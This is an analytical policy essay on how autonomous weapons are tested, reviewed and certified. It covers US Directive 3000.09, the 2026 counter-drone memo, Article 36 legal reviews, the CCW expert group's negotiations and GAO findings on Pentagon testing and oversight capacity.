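At the development review, the officials mostly check designs and plans. The drone's design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The drone must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, break off or ask the operator. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. The programme also needs a test plan to establish the drone's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, to a "sufficient standard" given what a mistaken attack could do.

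At the fielding review, officials need results from tests that assessed the drone under those realistic conditions and demonstrated that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it does something unintended. There must also be a system for monitoring changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use, and the full legal review must be finished.

The directive gives no error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean never engaging a target. The under secretary for research must oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Omitting a number is reasonable because the policy covers everything from missiles to armed boats, and no single rate would suit them all. But two sets of officials could read the same report on the drone and reach opposite decisions while both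 complying with the directive.

The directive also sets no deadline for the officials to answer. In cases of urgent military need, any of the four can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver of the two senior reviews. By its wording, the waiver leaves in place the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, but it removes the step at which senior officials confirm that somebody has carried them out. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver either. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit waivers and make the reviews transparent. Congress has since required notice of each waiver and a yearly report on approvals and deployments, so its members should learn more than the public does.

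### Horowitz's three myths

Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. In May 2025, in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he argued that myths about the directive were creating "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to autonomous weapons. People inside the Pentagon held back because they believed the directive prohibited weapons it allows.

Contrary to one myth, the directive does not ban any autonomous weapons. Any weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail its legal review, whether or not it was autonomous. Horowitz does expect some missions to win approval more easily than others. He finds it easier to imagine a convincing demonstration for algorithms that recognise enemy ships or aircraft than for ones that judge whether a person is a combatant.

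The directive does not require a human to be "in the loop", contrary to another myth. The phrase does not appear in the text, and Horowitz says his office left it out on purpose. In his example, a commander authorises force and a pilot launches a future air-to-air missile, which then looks for its target with computer vision and cannot be called back. He thinks people have exercised judgement here just as they do with today's radar-guided missiles, and that the difference is that "the seeker used to identify the target is now smarter".

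Horowitz also says the directive does not regulate research, experiments or prototypes. He is right that these do not need senior review, because formal development starts after early prototyping, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. But his wording is slightly too broad, because the directive applies to "design, development, acquisition, testing", and a prototype that troops take into operations counts as fielded. A team could build an experimental drone and fly it on a range without asking the three officials, but would need their approval before sending it to war.

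There is good evidence that people misread the directive. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described the same confusion before the 2023 rewrite, which evidently did not end it. In 2026 a Pentagon official, asked about new targeting doctrine, told reporters that "a human is always in the loop" for critical decisions (NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). The official may have been describing practice, but a programme manager could easily take the statement for a rule. Even a Just Security article about definitions calls it unclear whether "any armored vehicle" might count as a specific target group, although the directive's glossary directly rules this out.

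It is harder to show that misreading has kept any particular weapon out of service. Horowitz was well placed to see it happen, though he also has a reason to defend a text his own office wrote. His missile example also proves less than he suggests. A pilot can make an informed decision to launch only with some idea of how often the smarter seeker picks the wrong aircraft, and finding that out takes testing, even if everyone has read the directive correctly.

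### A policy written for fewer weapons

Senator Joni Ernst made a different complaint at a Senate hearing in May 2026. The administration had asked for $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomy group, known as DAWG, about 244 times its $225 million budget that year. Policy "really has to scale with it", she said, as Military Times reported. The number of new designs may not grow as fast as the budget, but even if it grew only tenfold, the same few officials, all of whom have other jobs, would have ten times as many files to read.

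Ernst also worried about AI that helps to choose targets and feeds them to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". This seems to me a real gap in the directive rather than a misreading of it. The directive covers weapon systems, which don't include software that only recommends targets. Suppose such software proposes forty targets, an operator approves each in a few seconds, and semi-autonomous missiles fly at them. The software has done most of the choosing, but it falls outside the directive, and the missiles need no senior review.

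Emil Michael, who must approve a weapon at the development review, agreed with Ernst that the policy "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, what enemies could do, and lessons from the war with Iran. He wanted it to distinguish between levels of risk, since a mine-clearing machine poses different dangers from a space-based interceptor that stops hypersonic missiles. He also expected the policy to change more often.

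President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the new version and required a review every year after that. Previously, the Pentagon had to review its directives only once every ten years. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the memorandum as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

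Parts of the memorandum could nevertheless produce more evidence. It calls for "rigorous" TEVV and gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for it. It also includes plans for an AI test range if Congress funds it. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this standard is very demanding, because a drone approved only for open desert would also have to perform to some level in a town.

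As far as public information shows, the Pentagon had not published the new directive by early December 2026, three months after it was due. Its testing requirements are therefore unknown, and the 2023 text is still the one to use. The Secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may learn of it before the public does. The standard testing methods could stay secret, because the memorandum allows classified versions.

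CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of an autonomous weapon system. I doubt this holds for certification. A new definition would change which weapons go through the senior reviews, but the officials reviewing the desert drone would still have the same test report. The revision would matter more if it specified what counts as "sufficient", or dropped the testing duties for weapons that skip the reviews.

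On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the services. He complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The team planning the command will also try a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

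Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. Vincent writes that such a command must be authorised by law. But according to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law, and only its wider budget and buying powers may need legislation. A Senate committee's bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing, so the organisation that wants the weapons could also run their most realistic trials.

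Britain's Ministry of Defence already has rules specifically for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. They apply to AI across the ministry, including software unrelated to weapons. Project teams assess a system's ethical risks, and the greater the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it. The organisations within the ministry also appoint senior officers to answer for responsible AI.

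This comes closer to the levels of risk that Michael wants than the American exemptions do. JSP 936 would still cover targeting software that escapes Directive 3000.09 because it is not a weapon. But the British approach requires somebody to judge how risky each system is, and a team in a hurry has a reason to understate the risk of its own system. An American programme office can at least check a short list of exemptions. JSP 936 requires testing and assurance throughout a system's life, but like the American directive it leaves each project to work out how much evidence is enough.

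### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems shows what faster approval looks like in practice. It covers equipment that detects, jams or shoots down drones, much of which involves no machine learning. A gun that selects incoming drones by itself under an operator's supervision would often be exempt from the senior reviews anyway, because it defends a base by firing at equipment. Ordinary paperwork held these systems up. The memo leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov, and is meant to reduce four sources of delay: permission to connect to military networks, radio spectrum, safety reviews and legal reviews.

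Some of its steps avoid repeating work. Others let an approver decide on less evidence, or make it easier to do so.

| Step | What it saves | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One Pentagon-wide process for network permission | Separate applications to different offices | The same, if the single process keeps the old checks |
| No repeat safety review of the same system, configuration and use | A second answer to the same question | The same |
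| Reuse of other services' approvals and test results | Repeat trials and paperwork | The same where conditions match, less where they differ |
| Legal reviews generally within ten days | Waiting | The same, with less time for lawyers to question it |
| Interim, conditional or time-limited approvals | Waiting for the final file | Often less when operators start using the system |
| Delay counted as a risk | Nothing directly | The same, but approvers may settle for less |

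The rule on safety reviews is the easiest to defend. A military service may not repeat a review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the Pentagon announcement reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. If the Army has established that an interceptor will not explode in its launcher, the Navy learns very little by repeating the review for the same launcher.

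An approver must use existing documents on a component, a test result or a use to speed up approval for other commanders who face the same threat. But distribution shift can occur even when the threat is the same. A gun that identified small drones perfectly over a desert range may encounter gulls and light aircraft at a coastal base. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force adopted standard testing guidelines in March, which should help one service see what another has tested, but an approver still has to check whether the desert trials included birds.

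The lawyers' ten-day limit starts only when they have the information they need, so they can still insist on test results. Ten days may be plenty for an interceptor much like older ones. For a gun with a new trained classifier, the lawyers would have to judge whether the trials resembled the place where the gun will fire, and most of them would need help from testers.

Approvers will issue interim approvals when testing points to "low or manageable risk". This does no harm if the tests are complete and only the paperwork is missing. But if the tests are half done, operators get a system that is less well understood than final approval would require. A limit on time or place can make up for some of this, as restricting the drone to open desert does.

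Counting delay as a risk is sound in principle, because an undefended base is dangerous too. Suppose the missing tests would take *m* months, drones do expected harm *D* in each month without a defence, and early fielding would cause extra expected harm *E* through faults the tests would have caught. The commander should field early if

*mD* > *E*

A commander can make at least a rough estimate of *D*, the harm from waiting, using records of past drone incursions, but has to guess at *E*, the harm from going ahead, because it depends on faults that nobody has looked for yet. The memo adds to this imbalance. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, but the public accounts describe no similar duty for one who approves it. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the request goes to the Secretary's office.

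Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth, in a corrected version dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections themselves changed the route for legal reviews. The September version gave a coordinating role to a deputy general counsel who worked with the manager for unmanned systems, a post Hegseth had created that summer. The November version removed this deputy and sent completed reviews through the task force's legal adviser. Hegseth had ordered that every approval barrier have a named owner, and within six weeks the Pentagon had to change who handled one. None of the corrections Vincent describes changed how much evidence an approver needs.

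### Faster approval of the same evidence

Critics of this remedy reply that approving a weapon faster produces no new evidence about it. If all three officials understood the directive perfectly and answered within a day of receiving the desert drone's file, the file would still contain the same trials in the same weather, and the same uncertainty about what the classifier responds to. A deadline for lawyers also does not supply the confidence that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, called for. He said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, and added that people must have confidence it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

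I think the critics are right about the desert drone but less so about approvals in general. Suppose three services would each have spent three weeks testing the same counter-drone gun. If two of them accept the other's results, they free six weeks on the test range. Testers could spend those weeks on fog, birds and jamming, and the Pentagon would get more evidence for the same effort. But somebody has to choose to use the time that way, and a department that records every delay as a risk gives its officials a reason to field the gun without the extra tests.

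Early fielding can also produce evidence if someone collects data on how the system behaves and acts on it, but a survey of Pentagon AI projects raises doubts about whether this will happen. For a report published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different project. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.

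Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know yet. The Pentagon office that helps teams follow its guidelines on responsible AI probably had too few staff to tell them much. In 2023 it had permission to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts.

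## The view that there is no binding standard to certify against

Many states and campaigners object less to slow approval than to each state writing its own standard for autonomous weapons, assessing its own weapons against it and rarely disclosing the result. If one army approves the desert drone after a year of trials and another approves it after a week, both can call it certified, and no international body checks either claim.

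### Rules without an error rate

Three rules of humanitarian law bind every state that goes to war. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and minimize civilian harm.

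None of these rules contains an error rate, and it would be hard to write one in. Suppose the drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank. If 20 civilian vehicles cross its search area during each mission, the expected rate is one wrong attack every 500 missions. Over a motorway that carries 20,000 vehicles in the same time, it is two per mission. The drone would meet a legal limit of one error in 10,000 vehicles in both places. Whether the harm is excessive also depends on what the attack achieves. Stopping an armoured column outside a city could justify a greater risk than destroying one parked tank would.

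The law also allows for honest mistakes. A gunner who fires on a bus because he reasonably mistook it for a troop carrier has not directed an attack at civilians. It is less clear how the law treats a commander who launches a drone with a measured error rate. She knows that it will hit some buses over enough missions, though not which ones. If those buses count as expected incidental harm, she can weigh them against the military advantage, and a better classifier makes the attack easier to justify. If they count as failures of distinction, no military advantage can excuse them, and it is hard to see what error rate would be low enough.

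Still, diplomats can write reliability figures into law when they want to. In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons revised its protocol on mines and set a limit for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. In a batch that only just meets the 10% limit, the back-up can therefore fail in at most one in a hundred of the mines that are left:

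0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

Manufacturers can check these figures at the factory, because a timer or a draining battery works in much the same way wherever the mine lands. But a classifier's error rate varies with the country and the season, so a treaty that set a figure for it would also have to specify the test conditions.

### What lawyers need from testers

The closest thing to certification in international law is the review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Each of the protocol's more than 170 parties must carry one out when it studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. A state that imports the desert drone must do its own review even if the seller has done one, and its lawyers may have little evidence besides the seller's test results.

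Those lawyers would look for a treaty that bans this kind of weapon and would find none. They would also consider whether the drone causes needless suffering, but an ordinary anti-tank warhead raises no serious doubt on that point. It is harder to decide whether soldiers can direct the drone at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and for that the lawyers depend on testers. They need to know how often it attacks the wrong thing, with separate figures for buses, lorries and people on foot in each kind of terrain and weather. They also need to know what it does under jamming, how far it flies if it finds nothing, and whether its operators can predict what it will attack.

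Article 36 requires states to determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so the lawyers can approve the drone for open desert and forbid it over towns. They judge it by its normal or expected use and don't have to consider every way soldiers could misuse it. This is sensible, but it gives whoever describes the expected use considerable influence over the outcome.

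Few states publish their reviews, and Article 36 does not require them to. A useful review of the drone would list the conditions in which it fails, which an enemy could exploit. It might also contain the maker's trade secrets, and governments generally keep legal advice private. These are decent reasons to hide the details of a review, but not to hide whether a state does reviews at all. Nobody keeps an official count, but probably about twenty states are known to have a regular procedure, most of them wealthy and Western. Others may review weapons case by case without announcing it, and some surely don't review them.

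Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons to make every provision on preventing harm legally binding. Such a treaty could extend the duty to review weapons to states that join it but have never joined the protocol, though it would not by itself make any state's reviews more rigorous.

### What the expert group agreed

The closest thing to a common standard is the set of elements the Geneva expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July draft, which prohibited using lethal autonomous weapons "where their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The draft called for testing and evaluation, including in "realistic and variable operational environments", and for the functions that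 identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". It also called for traceability and explainability, which would help investigators reconstruct what a weapon did and why.

Delegates argued about how realistic the tests had to be. In a United Nations transcript, one delegate asks for a reference to realistic simulations and says that tests must reflect the unpredictability of real combat, because these systems have cognitive limits and may be biased. The delegate also accepts an ICRC suggestion to add the word "representativeness". That word bears on the sampling problem, since fifty trials in the country where a weapon will be used can be more informative than a thousand elsewhere.

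The group had already agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and give operators appropriate training and instructions. The July draft included detailed measures for putting human judgement and control into practice, and the ICRC urged states to keep them.

Some wording softened in the final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presenting a revised draft on 3 September. An earlier version had asked states to ensure an understanding of the systems. He changed this to ensuring that the systems "can be understood", because actual understanding is hard to guarantee. The drone could meet the new wording if a test report explained its weaknesses, even if no commander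 had read the report and nobody using the drone understood its effects.

Some delegations objected that humanitarian law has no agreed meaning for predictability and related qualities, but he kept the language and clarified what the terms require. He did remove a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

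The final text kept much of this. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting later in September, records In den Bosch saying that the text contains measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life. These measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

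The report also kept its paragraph on legal reviews. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate listed that paragraph on 4 September among those that use the word "must". Türkiye reads even "must" as creating no new duty. Its delegate added that nobody should read the report as requiring the sharing of proprietary technology, source code or training data.

Delegates disagreed throughout about the role of people. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Türkiye's statement in September refers to "control and human judgment", where "human" describes only the judgement. This word order may be how delegates got past the disagreement. Türkiye also said the words do not require constant direct control.

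Even if every state accepted these elements as binding, officials reviewing the desert drone would still have to decide for themselves what "adequately" means, just as American officials now have to decide what "sufficient" means. The elements would be more useful against an army that had run no realistic trials. Today that army can claim to have met whatever standard it set for itself, but it could hardly claim to meet the elements.

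### What the Red Cross wanted added

The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted two further provisions. One would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. An earlier draft contained this limit, but the chair's July text dropped it. The ICRC argues that other objects can stop being lawful targets before the weapon reaches them, and gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians.

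This limit would do more for certification than most of the text that states agreed on. It rules out buses and farm lorries as targets, whatever they are carrying, and leaves engineers with kinds of object that a camera can at least sometimes recognise. Testers could then measure errors against a definite set of targets. Surrendering crews and tanks displayed outside museums would still be a problem. The limit also has a military disadvantage, because armies use civilian lorries to move ammunition, and a drone under this rule would have to let those lorries pass unless a person selected them as targets.

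The other provision would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, meaning any system that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

### An instrument to be elaborated by 2028

States took the elements to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November. Support for new law had grown a great deal since the previous conference, in December 2021. At that time, 40 countries were calling for it, and Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). That conference ended with an agreement to hold ten more days of talks in 2022, if funding allowed. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August 2026 over 70 states,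 66 of them parties to the convention, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) also called on the parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states supported a committee resolution that called for negotiating an instrument, according to an ICRC statement that Anews quotes. But the General Assembly cannot compel the convention's parties to negotiate, and the parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block negotiations.

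Seven countries formally proposed treaty negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to NPR and Politico reports cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). It also kept out observers such as the European Union, and delegates continued talking informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

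Accounts differ on France's position but roughly agree on Germany's. According to Stanciuc, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, lists both countries among the states that opposed new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. The two accounts of France are compatible only if The Guardian's reporter counted anything short of a fully binding treaty as opposition.

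Countries at the UN talks agreed on 21 November that the group of experts will "elaborate" an instrument and report in 2028. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group can recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, but is not obliged to. Several states that had wanted a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

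Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". That is true, though Russia will have the same veto in 2028. Each state will go on applying its own standard to weapons that come up for approval before then.

### Weapons that no test could qualify

Campaigners want a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. No amount of evidence would be enough to certify a prohibited weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly called for a protocol of this kind before the November conference.

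The case for a ban is strongest for weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killings, including of soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Even soldiers often struggle to tell whether a man with his hands half raised is surrendering. But this argument depends on how well machines perform. If a classifier recognised surrender more reliably than frightened young soldiers do, banning weapons that used it could lead to more deaths.

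The ICRC also worries that police forces might adopt the weapons and that armed groups might acquire and modify them. Greater accuracy doesn't address this, and any certification is weak here because a certificate limits only the army that asked for it. If a militia captures the drone, the classifier works just as well, but nobody is left to enforce the conditions of use. Militias can capture rifles too, and no treaty bans those, but a rifle needs someone to carry it and aim it at each victim, while one person could release a great many drones.

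Campaigners also make a moral argument against "digital dehumanisation", by which they mean reducing people to data that a machine acts on. Anyone who accepts this argument would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake, and good or bad test results probably wouldn't sway people who don't accept it. Certification therefore has little to add to the disagreement.

The landmine ban is the obvious precedent. The convention's 1996 rules allowed some anti-personnel mines if they destroyed themselves reliably enough. States that thought this inadequate negotiated a separate treaty in 1997, in talks where no state had a veto. It bans anti-personnel mines however reliably they switch themselves off, so a maker who cut the failure rate from one in a thousand to one in a million would still have a banned weapon. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. In 2021 Human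 Rights Watch suggested the same route for autonomous weapons, also citing the later ban on cluster munitions.

Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, and by February 2026 all five withdrawals had taken effect. They left because they feared Russia and wanted mines on their borders. About 160 states remain, so the ban has not collapsed, but it held least well where governments thought they might soon need the weapon.

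That is a bad sign for a ban on autonomous weapons, which the large military powers value far more than they valued mines. Compliance would also be harder to check. An inspector can recognise an anti-personnel mine by looking at it, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether their software waits for a person to choose the target. Even so, a ban could influence the many states that buy weapons rather than design them, and manufacturers might be reluctant to make products that most countries could not import.

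### The case for national review

States that oppose a treaty still accept that autonomous weapons are subject to law. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia also wants states to choose their own methods of human control. ThePrint reported in March that the United States similarly argues that existing law is enough.

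This view has some merit. The rule of distinction applies to an attack with any weapon, including one that uses a neural network, and diplomats did not need to foresee that technology for the rule to cover it. A treaty written around today's classifiers might fit future weapons badly, and amending it would again take years. A national reviewer can examine the actual drone, along with secret test results that no government would give a foreign inspector, and can set limits that suit the drone's mission. The motorway arithmetic also supports this view because it shows why a single worldwide error rate would be a poor rule.

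Russia also argues that these weapons can reduce the harm of war. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions gives this some support. It exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. The states that wrote the exemption were trying to protect civilians, and evidently thought a submunition that detects a vehicle was better than dozens that explode wherever they land. But the exemption depends on design features, so it is not evidence of how often the submunitions' sensors identify targets correctly.

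The opposing states' case is weakest where it relies on reviews that outsiders cannot check and that many states may not do. Even if existing law is adequate, a hurried ministry could approve a badly tested drone. A government could keep secret which camera images fool the classifier and still disclose whether it reviewed the weapon, whether the testers were independent of the maker, and what kinds of terrain and weather the trials covered. States could also agree on how to test without agreeing on a passing score, for instance by requiring separate results for each set of conditions in which an army intends to fight. States that import their drones would gain the most from this, because Article 36 makes them responsible for a weapon that somebody else tested.

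## The view that testing is too late, too thin and too weakly staffed

Much of the testing advice that an importing state would need is already public, including two long guidebooks on testing AI and autonomous systems that the Pentagon published in 2025. Some people conclude that testers already have usable methods but weapons programmes seldom follow them. In their view, testers arrive after engineers have settled the design, there are too few of them, and a programme office in a hurry can ignore their advice. Nearly all the public evidence for this view is American, so it may not hold for other armies.

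### Half of the test office

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and that this work slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

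The order did not change the services' own test organisations, which run the trials, but it removed people who check their work. Suppose the Army plans to test the desert drone on one range in one dry month, with no civilian vehicles present. The Army's testers answer to the leaders of a service that wants the drone, but an analyst in the Director's office does not, and can advise against approving the plan until it includes buses and a dust storm.

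Someone has to read the plan closely to notice that it leaves out the buses. The office had more than 200 programmes on its oversight list, about two per staff member before the cut and more than four after it. It therefore has to review each programme less closely or drop some of them.

Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee important programmes. CNN reported that the order came soon after the office had decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project, though the timing alone does not establish a motive. The previous December, less than six months before it lost half its staff, the office had published a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

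Hegseth's complaint about redundancy has some merit. If the Army's testers and the Director's analysts study the same recordings and reach the same conclusion, the second study adds little. But nobody knows beforehand which studies will agree, and the Director's reports matter most when the two disagree. No public evidence shows that a faulty weapon has passed testing because of the cut. Such evidence would be hard to get. If the office reports fewer faults next year, weapons may have improved or fewer people may have looked.

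### What ten projects can show

Two months before the cut, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended that testers get involved sooner and learn more about what they are testing. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) proposes that the Pentagon flag projects with features that make assurance difficult early, while mistakes are still cheap to fix. It also warns of "hidden AI", learned components that a supplier has put into a product without testers or users knowing. Testers who believe that a drone's vehicle detector follows written rules will test it just inside and just outside each limit, as they would with Phalanx, and miss the failures specific to a trained model.

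The October 2026 survey of ten Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives a rare view of what programmes do in practice. Officials from four of the projects said that their teams had not identified any operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The six projects with known risks could well be the better-run ones, because every tool for finding targets carries some operational risk. A team that has identified none has probably not looked very hard, unless its project was still at an early stage.

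The answers about requirements are more worrying. In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six tenets for responsible AI, covering matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ reported that four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with these tenets. EconoTimes describes the answer more strongly, saying that no requirements matched the tenets. Either way, the mismatch matters because contractors build to the requirements. If the Army doesn't require a drone to record what it identified as a tank, the contractor has no reason to add a recorder, and testers cannot fail the drone for lacking one.

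Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after fielding. The other three answered "don't know," which suggests that their teams had not yet made monitoring part of the design, though their systems may still be monitored.

The ten answers don't show how common any of this is. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and its officials thought the true number was higher. GAO surveyed ten organisations about one project each rather than drawing projects at random, so the Space Force counted for as much as the Army. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't knows" would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. But ten projects are enough to refute a claim that every Pentagon project follows the department's own guidelines. Officials answered between June and August 2025, so the survey mostly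 describes the department before its January 2026 strategy required it to move faster.

GAO's findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer supplies guidance on responsible AI, and the services and agencies carry it out. The division responsible for that guidance had filled three of its ten posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the 64 lines of work in a plan the Pentagon had adopted four years earlier were still incomplete in April 2026. The working council through which the services share problems and solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four organisations said that working together could have eased difficulties they had in those months.

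Filling the other seven posts might help less than it appears, because the January strategy also changed what "responsible AI" covers. According to GAO, it now includes using models free from usage policies that "may limit lawful military applications", the kind of restriction Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over. New employees could therefore spend their time on contract terms instead of testing.

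The Pentagon also cannot easily say how many qualified testers it has. An earlier GAO report recounts that the department made AI expertise a workforce priority in 2018, and that in 2021 a national commission called its shortage of AI talent one of the greatest obstacles to being ready for AI by 2025. In October 2026 GAO was still urging Congress to make the department assign someone to identify its AI workforce, with a timetable. A GAO review of federal AI purchases also found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from them, including lessons about testing requirements. One programme can therefore repeat another's mistake, such as signing a contract that gives testers no access to the training data.

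### Guidance and obligation

Alissa Czyz, who directed the October review, pointed out that the six tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, according to KJZZ. The two guidebooks do not bind programme offices either. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to test autonomous weapons, but a programme can comply by bringing in testers near the end.

An earlier GAO report compared the Pentagon's binding test policies with the practices of companies that bring complicated products to market quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the design changes, and collect users' opinions throughout. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reported that some of these practices appear in Pentagon policy for software and urgent purchases, but that they are largely missing from the policies for major programmes and the faster "middle tier" route. Those two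 routes account for most of the money the Pentagon spends on weapons. Whether testers help to shape the desert drone could therefore depend on which purchasing route its programme office picks.

GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The Navy turned down a proposal to require test plans that formalise continuous user input. It replied that its policy already directs programmes to work with fleet operators and testers when they define missions, measures and conditions. That answer is reasonable for the start of a programme but weaker for a learned system, whose behaviour may change each time engineers retrain it, long after operators have helped to define the mission.

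### Testing before the design is fixed

Upstream experimentation, meaning trials with testers and operators during research and early development, would be useful for any weapon, but it matters more for weapons whose behaviour is learned. Testers lose very little if they don't see a pressure mine until it leaves the factory, but if they first see the desert drone at its final trials, they can only sample its behaviour and have to infer the rest from how engineers built it.

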